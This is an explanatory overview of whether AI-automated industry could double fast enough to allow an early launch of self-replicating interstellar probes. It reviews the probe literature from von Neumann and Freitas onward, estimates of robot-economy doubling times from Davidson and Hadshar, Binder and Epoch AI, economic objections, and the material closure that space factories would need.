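# AI-Driven Industrial Growth and the Early Launch of Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes

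## The claim and what it depends on

A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that can travel to another star, stop there, and build copies of itself from local material. No such craft exists, and neither does a factory on Earth that can copy itself without human workers. Scientists have written about these probes since the 1970s, mostly in debates about why humanity has found no trace of other civilisations. More recently, some researchers who study advanced AI have argued that AI could lead to the first launch within decades, perhaps within years, and that whoever launched first might claim star systems before rivals could reach them.

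The argument begins with transformative AI, meaning AI able to do essentially all the cognitive work that people do, including directing robots and research. Once such AI runs factories that build robots and further factories, the number of human workers stops limiting output. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, use that title for the rapidly accelerating growth that would follow, and they tentatively put the first doubling of the robot population at about a year. Getting from there to a claim on the stars takes a good many further steps. Seven things have to be true:

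1. AI automates physical work as well as office work and research.
2. Automated industry doubles quickly, and goes on doubling many times over.
3. Factories in space become self-sufficient, making their own parts from local material.
4. Those factories collect enough energy to send probes off at a useful speed.
5. A probe can survive the launch and the crossing, stop at its target, and copy itself there.
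6. The first launcher arrives first and keeps what it reaches.
7. Nobody stops the launch.

An early launch could still happen if condition 6 failed, but whoever launched would gain very little. The other six conditions affect whether anyone launches early at all.

The claim needs all seven conditions to hold, so it is less likely to be true than any one of them. If each had a 90% chance of holding, independently of the rest, all seven would hold 48% of the time. At 70% each, the figure is 8%. These figures are probably too low, because the conditions are linked. AI good enough to run every factory on Earth would also help to design mines and launchers for space. Some conditions can also be met in more than one way. In *Eternity in six hours*, the paper that supplies much of the physics, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) admit that their plan needs several designs to work together, but reply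 that most of the requirements have alternatives. That reply works fairly well for engineering, where one kind of brake can replace another. It is much less convincing for the last two conditions, since a spare engine design does not make a rival more willing to stand aside.

### Where the probe came from

The mathematician John von Neumann showed in the middle of the twentieth century that a machine can, in principle, reproduce itself. *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980) describes the simplest of his models as a box of cells on a grid, with a long tail of coded instructions. The box follows the instructions to arrange the inert cells around it into a second box without a tail, then copies its own tail and attaches the copy to the second box. Because the box uses the tail both as instructions to follow and as text to copy, the machine doesn't need to contain a complete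 description of itself, which would have to include a description of that description, and so on.

In von Neumann's other model, the machine assembles its copy from ready-made parts in a stockroom. Freitas noted that a probe at another star would have no stockroom and would need to carry far more descriptive data than any replicating machine yet built. Von Neumann's result therefore answers a logical objection to self-replication but doesn't show that such a probe can be built.

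Many writers call these craft "von Neumann probes". Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, found no evidence that von Neumann ever discussed interstellar use, and credit the first proposal in the scientific literature to Michael Arbib in 1974. Freitas followed with the first quantitative engineering study, which adapted Project Daedalus, a British design for a fusion-powered flyby of Barnard's star. His version would weigh about ten million tonnes with its fuel, cruise at 12% of the speed of light, and set down a 443-tonne seed factory (the smallest set of machines that can begin growing an industry from local material) on a moon of a giant planet. The seed would grow into a full factory that would build one new probe every 500 years.

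The physicist Frank Tipler made the idea famous in the same year by using it to argue against the existence of aliens. Tipler (1980), *Extraterrestrial intelligent beings do not exist*, argues that a civilisation would have to pay for only a few probes, because these would copy themselves and fill the galaxy in about 300 million years, a small part of its age. Since nobody has seen such a probe, Tipler concluded that no other intelligent civilisation exists. According to Centauri Dreams, a website on interstellar flight, Carl Sagan and William Newman called this solipsistic in a 1983 reply because it treated humanity as a special case merely for lack of any sign of others.

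Whether a probe took ten years or a thousand to copy itself made no difference to that quarrel. Barlow (2012), in *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes*, still allowed 1,000 years between a probe's arrival and the next launches, with a cruising speed of 1% of light speed. Barlow did improve on the picture people tend to have of a single object that moves about and duplicates itself like a bacterium. Barlow's probe carries a set of machines. Robots explore and mine, and a slow assembler refines what they gather and builds a large factory, which then copies the whole set. The two missing technologies were a drive and an AI system able to run the replication, and Barlow thought it reasonable to expect both within a few hundred years.

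### How AI entered the argument

Armstrong and Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, were also writing about aliens. They used exploratory engineering, which means working out what known physics would let a future civilisation build. They assumed that people will eventually be able to do under their own control anything that happens in nature, and that any task that can be performed can be automated. From these assumptions they derived a plan to turn Mercury into solar collectors in about 31 years and then use about six hours of the Sun's output to send probes towards every reachable galaxy.

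Those 31 years begin only once self-replicating machines exist, and Armstrong and Sandberg called such machines and AI plausible "over the next few millennia". If transformative AI arrives soon and can develop the machines quickly, it removes most of the wait before the 31 years begin.

Their paper also gives a motive for launching, which the seven conditions leave out. Armstrong and Sandberg observe that restraint fails if even one group able to expand chooses to and nobody can stop it. Some groups would go to spread their values and others to escape a dominant power. A power that wanted to prevent escapes might have to reach the destinations first, with what they call "police probes". This is a form of preemption, which includes both stopping a rival's launch and reaching its targets before it does. They conclude that "any risk is always minimised by grabbing the universe first", but they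 drew that conclusion about civilisations that cannot see or bargain with one another. Governments on one planet can do both, and can also attack one another, so the safest course for them is much less obvious.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025), combines the industrial and interstellar halves of the claim. It was published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI and that also produced Davidson and Hadshar's work on industrial growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that once industry exists off Earth, wide settlement of other stars looks feasible soon afterwards. The first missions would carry information and "growth machinery" but no living people. They also think a star system is probably easier to defend than to attack, so the first allocation of stars could become permanent. To show how little energy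 the launch would need, they calculate that sending ten billion 1-kilogram probes off at 99% of light speed would take less than a minute of the Sun's output. The calculation is correct for kinetic energy, but it leaves out losses in the launcher and the mass a probe needs in order to stop.

Few people have studied how soon AI could develop any of this. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, quotes the forecaster Ajeya Cotra's view that a fast-evolving population of superhuman AI agents would probably invent near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. Epoch AI finds it quite plausible that AI systems would improve very quickly after automating AI research, but objects that hardly anyone has estimated how hard it would be for them to develop a given technology, such as a self-replicating interstellar probe. Epoch AI could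 name only one public analysis of this kind, Damon Binder's design for a solar power system that robots could build. Confident dates for the probe therefore rest mostly on a general expectation about what very capable AI can do.

### Earth, the Sun, the galaxy

Jordan Stone, a visiting scholar at Forethought who trained in astrobiology, doubts that the race to the stars matters much, even if all the engineering works. Stone divides the competition for the long-term future into three stages. In the first, one actor might gain control of Earth through AI or self-replicating machines. If nobody does, actors compete for the Sun's energy, which one of them could capture with a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Control of the galaxy remains open only if that contest also ends without a winner. Stone guesses that the first stage settles about 70% of the long-term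 future and the second about 30%, leaving a negligible share for the interstellar stage.

The reasoning behind the last figure compares two hypothetical rivals in about 2040. One sends a craft straight to Alpha Centauri to build a Dyson swarm there and spread onward. The other builds a swarm around the Sun first and launches afterwards. Stone thinks the second has the advantage because it can launch thousands of probes using far more energy, and because it can interfere with the first rival as it grows, for instance by blocking the lasers meant to accelerate the early craft or slow it down. Without lasers the early craft would need rockets, and Stone doubts that these could make the trip in much less than a century. But if several actors had energy on the scale of a Dyson swarm, Stone is unsure whether any of them could reach everything first.

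These percentages are personal judgements, and Stone says that giving the interstellar stage so little weight may be a minority view, naming MacAskill and Moorhouse on the other side. Part of the disagreement arises because the percentages measure only when the winner emerges. An actor that had won the Sun could still go on to take the stars, which might be most of what it gained. Stone's case does count against one plan, in which an actor that is weak at home rushes to another star, but it assumes that the stronger rival notices in time and chooses to interfere. When a commenter suggested that growth on Earth alone would give one actor a decisive advantage, Stone also allowed that the middle stage, the contest for the Sun, might not matter very much.

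### Scales and doublings

The quantities in this subject are so far apart that it helps to have them side by side.

| Quantity | Approximate value |
|---|---|
| World energy use | 2 × 10¹³ watts |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts |
| Total output of the Sun | 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts |
| Mass of Mercury | 3.3 × 10²³ kg |
| Distance to the nearest star, Proxima Centauri | 4.2 light years |
| Distance to Barnard's star | 6 light years |
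| Stars within 100 light years | 15,000 |

Earth catches only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, which is why plans for large launches begin with collectors in space. (Forethought's figure of "two-billionths" is roughly four times too high.)

Speeds here are given as fractions of the speed of light, c, which is about 300,000 kilometres per second. Voyager 1, launched in 1977 and now in interstellar space, travels at about 17 kilometres per second, or less than 0.006% of c, and would need some 75,000 years to cover the distance to Proxima Centauri. The crossing would take 35 years at Freitas's 12% of c, eight and a half years at 50%, and a little over four at 99%. Going from 50% to 99% saves about four years but needs roughly 40 times as much energy per kilogram, which is hard to justify unless the target is very distant or a competitor is also heading for it.

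A perfectly efficient launcher would need less energy to bring one kilogram to 99% of the speed of light than the world now uses in eight hours. Whether a first launch needs a large share of the Sun's output depends mainly on how heavy the probe has to be. Armstrong and Sandberg used 30 grams as their model for the part that must arrive working and 500 tonnes as an upper limit, which is nearly 17 million times heavier.

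Getting from today's industry to the larger of these scales is a matter of repeated doubling. If the doubling time stays constant, then

time = doubling time × log₂(target / start)

The logarithm counts doublings. Growing from 1,000 robots to a million is a thousandfold increase, which takes ten doublings, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. That takes ten years if the stock doubles every year, or ten months if it doubles every month. Starting with twice as many robots saves one doubling.

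The Sun's total output is about 19 trillion times the world's present energy use. Growing that much requires only 44 doublings, or 44 years at one a year and under four years at one a month. After 34 doublings, the solar collectors would still be catching only about a thousandth of the Sun's light. The doubling time also determines how much of an advantage a lead gives. An actor one year ahead of its rival has twice as much industry if both double yearly, and about 4,000 times as much if both double monthly.

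The growth rate would not stay constant. Better methods would shorten the doubling time, while a scarce material, waste heat or a government's refusal would lengthen it. If the estimated doubling time is wrong by a factor of ten, the time needed to reach each milestone is wrong by the same factor. An error of that size in the starting stock shifts each milestone by a little over three doubling times.

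## How fast fully automated industry could grow

No fully automated industry exists, so researchers estimate its doubling time from what factories and robots cost and produce today, assuming that machines would do all the work and all the output would go into further growth. Several published estimates are about a year. How soon growth would reach that pace and how much faster it could get are far less certain.

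### From directed workers to very small machines

Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to take over physical work only after AI has taken over office work and research, partly because data on physical tasks are expensive to collect. A developer can also run millions of copies of a new AI system, whereas making a million units of a new robot would take years. In the meantime, AI could direct human workers. A labourer might wear a camera and microphone so that an AI system could follow the job and give advice, while other systems replanned the whole factory.

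Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Better-instructed workers would contribute a factor of two, since studies of mostly manual jobs put a worker three standard deviations above average at 1.6 to 1.9 times average output. Better-run firms would contribute a factor of three, and office workers moving into manual jobs another factor of two. The product is twelve, which they round down. The last factor looks doubtful because, as one reader pointed out, manual workers already far outnumber knowledge workers worldwide, so there aren't enough office workers to double the manual workforce. The other two factors may overlap, because having good workers itself makes a firm more productive. David Manheim thought the gain might be much larger if the bell curve behind the estimate is wrong and a few workers are many times better than the rest.

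Even a tenfold gain would happen only once, because the number of workers would still limit output. Compounding growth begins in the second stage, when robots and other machines do all the physical work, including making more machines. A network of factories would do the copying together, some making parts and others making the machines that make parts, so no single robot would need to copy itself.

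In the third stage, the machines shrink, because small things are quicker to build. Bacteria reproduce faster than large organisms, and a small object has more surface area relative to its mass for taking in material. The smallest machines Davidson and Hadshar imagine would assemble products atom by atom. Nobody has built such a general-purpose assembler, and the one-year estimate doesn't rely on one.

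### Where the one-year figure comes from

To estimate the first doubling of the robot stock, Davidson and Hadshar keep physical technology at its present level and assume plentiful AI to control the machines. Their preferred method compares what factories produce with what it cost to equip them:

doubling time ≈ value of physical capital / value added per year

Value added is a factory's sales minus the materials and services it buys. US manufacturing had $5.4 trillion of physical capital in 2022 and added $2.6 trillion of value, which gives 2.1 years. (Their note prints both figures in billions, and the fraction upside down. Trillions must be right, since manufacturing makes up about a tenth of a US economy that produced roughly $26 trillion that year.)

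The division leaves out compounding and wear. If new equipment went straight to work making more equipment, the answer would fall to 1.4 years, but replacing worn-out machines would use up part of the output. Davidson and Hadshar also consider that complex factories often take more than a year to build and that robots would have to replace the human labour that makes up about half of costs, but that the factories could run day and night. They then assume that AI management would cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, and so reach "roughly 1 year or less". Most of the improvement comes from this untested assumption. Without it, the calculation gives about two years.

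Their other method is to calculate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours, twice as productively, would do work worth $240,000 a year, so at a price of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months.

However, that price is based on an existing factory that will stay in use for perhaps ten years. If the robot stock doubled every year, new factories would have to earn back their cost in one year, and the factory cost in each robot would rise tenfold. If it doubled every two years, the factory cost would rise fivefold. A robot would earn nearly five times its original price in those two years, enough to cover the increase. Building factories quickly would also cost more. These corrections lengthen the doubling time to between one and two years, and removing the cost of human engineers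 and managers brings it back to about one year.

Davidson and Hadshar put less weight on the robot calculation. Its weakness is that it values robot labour at a human wage, which millions of robots would push down. Even their preferred figure is imprecise, since one appendix puts the first doublings at "a few years". In the discussion that followed, one of them also acknowledged an unstated assumption that all output goes into further growth. Economies now reinvest about 20% of what they produce, and at that rate each doubling would take five times as long.

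### Growing the whole supply chain

A car factory can't double without more steel, electricity and mining, and those industries need more equipment in turn. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, replaced the single ratio with government tables of what 398 American industries buy from one another and how much equipment each needs. Binder solves for the growth rate *g* in

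x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the yearly output of every industry. Ax is what industries use up in production, such as the steel that goes into cars, and Dx is the output that replaces worn-out equipment. B gives the equipment an industry needs per dollar of yearly output, so gBx is the new equipment required for growth at rate *g*. With no output going to consumers, the solution for *g* is the fastest steady growth rate that present production methods allow, and the doubling time is 0.69/*g*.

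Binder then adds costs one at a time. The doubling times below, in years, are for plants that run day and night with normal maintenance stops and for plants that never stop.

| Costs included so far | With normal stops | Without stops |
|---|---|---|
| None: free labour | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Robots and computers in place of workers | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| Dearer mining and energy | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Construction and delivery delays | 1.2 | 0.73 |
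| A share of output for consumers | 2.2 | 1.2 |

A robot's payback time is a poor guide to how fast the industry around it can grow, because buildings, metals and power take much longer to earn back their cost. By Binder's figures, a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. Even if robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the doubling time in the second row would lengthen only from 0.88 to 1.5 years.

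Power is the hardest part. Quadrupling the economy with present methods would largely exhaust the world's oil, and Binder thinks climate effects would rule out burning coal on that scale. With solar panels and four hours of battery storage, the economy would double in about a year and a half, not counting delays and consumption. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that a reliable supply needs far more than four hours of storage, and Binder agreed, so the doubling time with solar is probably longer.

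All these numbers are for an economy already arranged for growth, whereas the real one makes too many consumer goods and services. Machinery would have to rise from 1% of American output to 17%, and primary metals from 0.6% to nearly 7%. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models this change while keeping consumption at today's level. Energy production, the slowest of the essential industries to expand, takes about four years to double for the first time and roughly half as long to double again. Saving more than about 70% of output hardly speeds this up, because the machinery and construction industries can't expand any faster. Scrapping existing buildings and equipment for parts would gain a few months at most. The headline figure leaves out the slow first doubling, which adds years to the time needed before an early launch.

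After that, growth could exceed one doubling a year even without new inventions. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder removes offices, payroll systems and drivers' cabs, and replaces thirty-year machines with cheaper ones that wear out sooner. Some old methods also become attractive again once robots have made labour cheap. A 1947 steel mill, for example, employed more people than a modern one but used less equipment per tonne of steel. With such changes, Binder's central estimate is a doubling every four to eight months. This is less secure than the estimate for present methods because it combines industries from different decades and relies on a guess about how flimsy machines can be.

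One of Binder's readers suspected that advanced computer chips would be the main bottleneck, because the industry is so complex and its lead times so long, but still expected fairly fast growth overall. Binder replied that chips make up a small share of the equipment the economy needs, but had not examined the chip industry separately. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, the researcher Carl Shulman considers whether higher chip prices could fund expansion. In 2022 the chipmaker TSMC had about $100 billion of plant and $70 billion of revenue. It could have paid for all that plant in a single year by charging roughly two and a half times as much, and Shulman thinks buyers would accept such a rise if a $30,000 chip could do the work of a skilled professional. High prices would certainly pay for more chip factories, but neither Binder nor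 Shulman settles whether they would also make the specialised lithography machines arrive sooner.

### What robot makers can produce now

Actual production gives a check on the first few years. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, compiled output for five kinds of robot:

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly output |
|---|---|---|
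| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The average doubling time across the categories is about three years. Humanoid robots appear to have a much shorter doubling time, but they are growing from a tiny base, and most buyers want them for research or publicity because the robots can do little useful work.

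Denain and Rivière used wartime production to estimate how sudden demand could speed up manufacturing. During the Second World War, the yearly growth factor of American fighter plane output rose from 1.25 to 2.8. In the cases most like robotics, such a surge in demand multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. At that pace, production of robotic arms, drones and wheeled robots would double every 10 to 16 months. Synthetic rubber is a less encouraging precedent, because the United States took four years to build that industry from almost nothing, even with wartime urgency and government money.

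The first delay is building new factories. Tesla's Shanghai plant produced trial cars eight months after groundbreaking, and Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic for China if money is not a constraint. In most Western countries, building a factory takes two years or more, though converting an old car plant can take under a year.

The next obstacle is the supply of precision reducers, gearboxes that turn the fast, weak spin of a motor into slow, strong movement at a joint. The humanoid design in the study needs six planetary reducers, and the world makes about three million of those a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if no other industry bought any. Supply of a second type of reducer sets the same limit. But reducers don't have to be made as precisely as chips, and Denain and Rivière think output could grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand soared. In their scenario, demand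 takes off at the end of 2027, and by the end of 2030 factories are making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year if the expansion goes well.

The study doesn't contradict a one-year doubling, because it assumes ordinary human managers and workers and leaves out robots that build robots, which the faster estimates depend on entirely. Going from 16,000 humanoids a year to 5 million within five years would mean doubling output about every seven months. The study does show that the first useful robots would enter a supply chain built for something else, and that a new factory or gearbox line would take most of a year even in the fastest country.

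### When each doubling comes sooner

Growth would speed up if robots became cheaper to make. An experience curve describes the regular fall in a product's unit cost each time its cumulative production doubles. If robots and the factories that make them cost half as much, the same output could pay for twice as many, and the growth rate would double.

Davidson and Hadshar found no reliable experience curve for robots, so they used data from other industries. Costs halve after one to two and a half doublings of production in the hardware industries they looked at, after two to ten in energy, and after about three in the economy as a whole. Their table lists 0.2 doublings for Moore's law, the long fall in the cost of computing. One reader could not reconcile this with the usual figure for chips, which is nearer two. The 0.2 probably comes from a study that counted cumulative research spending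 instead of units produced. Davidson and Hadshar exclude Moore's law as an outlier and expect the robot stock to double one to five times before its growth rate doubles.

Let that number be n, and let the first doubling take a time T. The first n doublings take T each, the next n take T/2 each, the n after that T/4, and so on. The total is

nT × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 2nT

The total time never exceeds 2nT, however many doublings follow. If T is one year, the limit is two years for n = 1, six for n = 3 and ten for n = 5. Growing from present energy use to the Sun's whole output takes 44 doublings, which would last just under ten years at n = 5, compared with 44 years if the doubling time stayed at one year. Taken literally, though, the formula gives infinite output at a fixed date. At n = 1 the forty-fourth doubling would last about four millionths of a second, so the formula must fail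 long before that doubling.

Construction time is one reason. Suppose that capital K would grow at rate r if new equipment worked immediately, but that everything takes a time τ to build and install. Binder's simplified model is then

dK/dt = r × K(t − τ), which gives g = r × e^(−gτ)

where *g* is the growth rate actually achieved. With a three-month delay and r = 1 per year, the stock doubles in about ten months. Make the equipment a hundred times more productive and the doubling time falls only to about four weeks, a twelvefold improvement. Once the delay is long compared with the doubling time, cheaper robots help very little, and only faster building makes much difference.

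Costs also stop falling. A commenter on the Forethought note observed that for most of history, firewood cost about the same however much of it people cut, until machines took over the logging. A co-author agreed that experience curves probably flatten as a technology nears its limits, and that only research into a different approach restarts them. Research can't accelerate without limit either. In Epoch AI's *Economics of AI*, the economist Phil Trammell gives the example of engineers brought in to improve an assembly line. More engineers make faster progress, but there is a limit to what any number of them can achieve in five minutes.

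Growth would also run out of room on Earth. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 100 trillion robots as efficient as human bodies. That is a billion times the number of humanoids built by 2025, or 30 doublings, and in their middle case those doublings would cut the doubling time from a year to a few hours. But the number is that high because it starts from almost no robots. World energy use would reach the same 5% of sunlight after only about nine doublings. If power stations, steelworks and mines improve only as their own output grows, nine doublings would bring the doubling time down to about six weeks at n = 3 and six months at n = 5. More efficient machines would allow somewhat more doublings, as would moving industry off Earth. Davidson and Hadshar warn that any equipment with a slower experience curve than robots could hold back the rest.

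### Flies, rats and the fastest possible factory

Living things show that some complicated machines can copy themselves quickly. Bacteria can double in hours, but Davidson and Hadshar thought them too simple to build an economy, so they looked at animals with brains. In good conditions, fruit fly populations double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. From this they took "days or weeks" as an upper bound on how fast robot populations could double.

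A commenter asked why anyone should expect evolution to have found the fastest possible replicator, when nobody treats the cheetah as a limit on the speed of vehicles. On that view, biological replication rates are a lower bound on what machines can achieve. A coauthor of the Davidson and Hadshar paper agreed that "upper bound" was wrong but would not call the rates a lower bound, because flies may lack the strength and intelligence to rebuild an industrial economy. Animal replication rates are therefore a rough guide that could be too high or too low.

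Another problem with the comparison to flies and rats is that they eat food that other organisms grew, while an automated industry has to build its own power supply. Another commenter cited a review in which solar panels took one to four years to generate the energy that went into making them, and concluded that a solar-powered factory could not copy itself in less than a year. Shulman gives lower figures of under a year for the best panels and about two-thirds of a year for thin films in equatorial deserts. He adds that rapid expansion lengthens these times, because the energy that goes into each panel factory is spread over fewer panels.

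These limits apply to today's panels. Duckweed, a floating plant that gathers all its own sunlight, can double in days. Solar panels have also improved, with prices falling from about $1,800 a watt in the 1950s to about $1, and Shulman thinks another tenfold improvement would allow a doubling every month. An engineer who commented on Binder's series used a different method to estimate a doubling time of about five weeks. He argued that most industrial processes run roughly five times faster at one-fifth the size, so a miniature industry could multiply first and build full-sized goods afterwards. He found some exceptions, including ovens and electric motors.

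Monthly doublings are therefore physically plausible, but nobody has designed an industry that would achieve them. One enthusiast proposed growing swarms of engineered flies and merging them into large "biorobots" by something like metamorphosis. He calculated that 1,000 flies could multiply into enough living matter for ten billion robots in 100 days. His arithmetic is correct, but as one Forethought author replied, metamorphosis reshapes a single animal and is no precedent for fusing millions. The calculation also leaves out the food that a billion tonnes of flies would need.

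### Objections from economics

Vasco Grilo reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, and remarked that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. Many economists do not expect one. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) mentions a well-known forecast that AI will add about 1% to American output over a decade, and objects that the forecast assumes AI will stay roughly as capable as it was in 2023. Such forecasts barely conflict with Binder's tables, because they concern AI that does some of the work, while the tables assume machines do all of it.

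Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023) examines the objections in the most detail. It defines growth as explosive when world output exceeds its previous peak by 30% in a year, a rate that doubles output in about 2.6 years. Growth could meet that definition and still be much slower than Davidson and Hadshar expect.

The basic case for explosive growth is that investment can increase the number of machines but not the number of people. If AI can replace people, investment can also increase the supply of every kind of labor, and standard models then give very fast growth even without new technology. In one model, AI workers are cheap enough for explosive growth if each needs about $15,000 of computing and the economy saves a fifth of its output. If each needed ten times as much computing, explosive growth looked unlikely at 2023 prices.

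The objection they treat most mathematically is that a few tasks will resist automation and hold up all the others. Let f be the share of tasks that machines can't do, and let ρ be a negative number that falls as tasks become harder to substitute for one another. If machines supply everything else without limit, and people move to the remaining tasks, output rises by a factor of

f^((1 − ρ)/ρ)

With ρ at −2, which Erdil and Besiroglu consider pessimistic, output can grow 32-fold if people still do 10% of tasks. Over ten years, that is 41% a year. If people still do 25% of tasks, output can grow only eightfold, or 23% a year, which is below the threshold. The share of tasks left to people could stay high if they can't trust AI with important decisions and insist on making them themselves. In Binder's simpler version, one task in 20 needs a human and output can still grow 20-fold, by which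 time he expects AI to have mastered the remaining tasks. His calculation assumes that workers freed by automation are able and willing to do whatever tasks are left.

Some inputs are slow or impossible to multiply. Erdil and Besiroglu use the long record of accelerating growth to estimate a chance of about 40% that a new bottleneck appears before growth becomes ten times faster. They then lower that estimate because energy use and built-up land could both expand at least a hundredfold. Mines are a more immediate worry. A critic of Davidson and Hadshar said that exploring and assessing a deposit takes over a decade, and that planning and building the mine takes more than four years. One of the two replied that a long lead time need not set the doubling time, since an economy doubling every year could open eight times as much capacity every three years. That works if planners order mines years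 before industry needs them and better exploration keeps finding deposits.

Automation might also take a long time, with physical work automated last. If output rose 10,000-fold at an even rate over 80 years, growth would never reach 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that automation could take much more than 30 or 40 years, and they point out that automating the last tasks would raise output the most, so growth would be concentrated towards the end. Binder treats slow adoption as a delay of a few years, which is small compared with the uncertainty about when transformative AI arrives. That is fair when estimating the long-run size of the economy, but a few years could considerably shift the date of a first launch.

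Regulation could slow growth for longer if enough governments wanted it to. Erdil and Besiroglu expect controls on AI to resemble nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it. They also note that England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, but smugglers defeated the bans. Binder argues that a country that refused the robots would see its neighbours grow rich, so eventually "someone would say yes". Erdil and Besiroglu judged each of these obstacles unlikely to prevent explosive growth, and warned against multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent. In 2023 they gave about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century.

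Demand could also limit growth. One of Binder's readers asked who would buy a car every other day. Another answered that factories can keep supplying other factories as long as somebody has a use for them, such as an arms race or a plan to remake the world. Reinvesting everything would be a political choice, and Binder calculates that an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months. *When will AI transform the physical world?* (Davidson and MacAskill, Forethought, 2026) discusses why authoritarian governments might have an advantage here, and whether one could lose the race to advanced AI and still win the industrial race that follows.

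## Making every part from local materials in space

A factory on Earth can buy whatever it can't make. A factory on the Moon would have to wait for a rocket to deliver those parts, and one at another star would have only what it had brought and what it could dig up. Material closure is the share of a factory's own mass that it can make from local material. A lunar factory with 96% closure would import the other 4% of the mass of every machine it added.

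That 4% can hold back everything else. Suppose a factory makes a share c of its own mass, and rockets bring at most I tonnes of parts a year. Each new tonne of factory uses up 1 − c tonnes of imports, so the most the factory can add in a year is

I / (1 − c)

If I is 1,000 and c is 0.96, the limit is 25,000 tonnes a year. A 100-tonne factory that doubled every year would reach that limit after eight years. Over the next ten years it would grow only elevenfold, even if nothing wore out, whereas continued doubling would have made it a thousand times larger. If machines last ten years, replacing them eventually takes all the imports, and the factory stops growing at about 250,000 tonnes.

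Raising closure from 96% to 99.6% lets the same imports support ten times as much industry. An industry that doubles every year would then reach the import limit only 3.3 years later. Industry on the scale of a planet could import almost none of its mass. If an industry as heavy as Mercury imported one millionth of its mass, Earth would have to send 330 trillion tonnes.

At another star, I is zero. A probe that carries S tonnes of parts it can't make can add S / (1 − c) tonnes of machinery in total. If chips made up a thousandth of the mass, one tonne of chips would supply 1,000 tonnes of machinery, and then growth would stop. To keep copying itself from star to star, a probe needs 100% closure.

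### Closing the list of parts

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study group worked out what full closure would take. Its report was *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, and the National Space Society's website hosts the chapter on factories as *1982 Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982). The group imagined taking every machine apart and listing the parts. Some parts need tools that aren't on the list, so the parts of those tools must be added too. If each part adds at least one new part on average, the list never ends. If each adds an average of half a part, the list ends at twice its original length, and if each adds an average of nine-tenths of a part, it ends at ten times.

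Earth's economy must contain a complete set of machines, since its machines, with people's help, make all its other machines. The group therefore thought full closure was possible in principle, but did not know how small a complete set could be. A later paper from Carleton University in Canada, *Are self replicating machines feasible*, treats closure close to 100% as the most critical issue for self-replication, because a factory must make every part of itself and every tool that makes those parts.

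A self-copying factory also has to generate its own power and direct its own work. Directing the work includes storing a description of the whole factory, which has become easy. Freitas and Zachary (1981), who presented the NASA group's lunar design at a conference, estimated the description at 272 billion bits (34 gigabytes), which is less than an ordinary phone now holds.

### Four designs

The NASA group's own design starts with a 100-tonne seed. Robots would melt lunar soil into paving, put up a roof of solar cells and dig a ring-shaped pit around the site. Chemical plants would separate the soil into elements, other machines would cast and cut parts, and robots would assemble them. After a year of setting up, the seed would make its own mass in new machinery every year.

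The group chose both numbers, 100 tonnes and one year, in advance as trial values. Freitas and Zachary explain that 100 tonnes lay between Freitas's 443-tonne interstellar seed and earlier estimates of 15 to 107 tonnes for lunar factories that would only partly copy themselves. Some equipment also has a minimum practical size, which limits how small a seed can be. For example, the smallest practical acid plant for processing soil weighs about a tonne, and the design needs two. The group then estimated what machinery a one-year pace would require and found the total consistent with 100 tonnes. This check was rough, since estimates of the power needed range from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts.

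Freitas and Zachary projected that this seed would grow to produce about a million tonnes a year after ten years. They assumed that all the machines would work together on each new copy, so that every addition would contribute immediately. If each factory built only its own copy, output after ten years would be about 50,000 tonnes a year.

The study also includes a closure figure of 90 to 96%, but this comes from earlier work on space factories that did not copy themselves. L5 News' *Off Planet Industry* describes one of them, a crewed plant in space that would use mostly lunar material to build one solar power satellite of roughly 100,000 tonnes each year. Making 96% of a satellite from lunar material is much easier than making 96% of the plant that builds it.

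Freitas had to assume full closure for the interstellar seed, because no supplies could follow it. The seed would grow from 443 to 346,000 tonnes in 500 years, doubling about every 52 years, and would then spend another 500 years building a probe. Starting on the probe immediately, with only the machines the seed had brought, would take 390,000 years instead of 1,000. As in the NASA design, Freitas fixed the timetable first and then worked out which machines could meet it. He assumed ore refineries ten times as productive for their weight as those of 1980.

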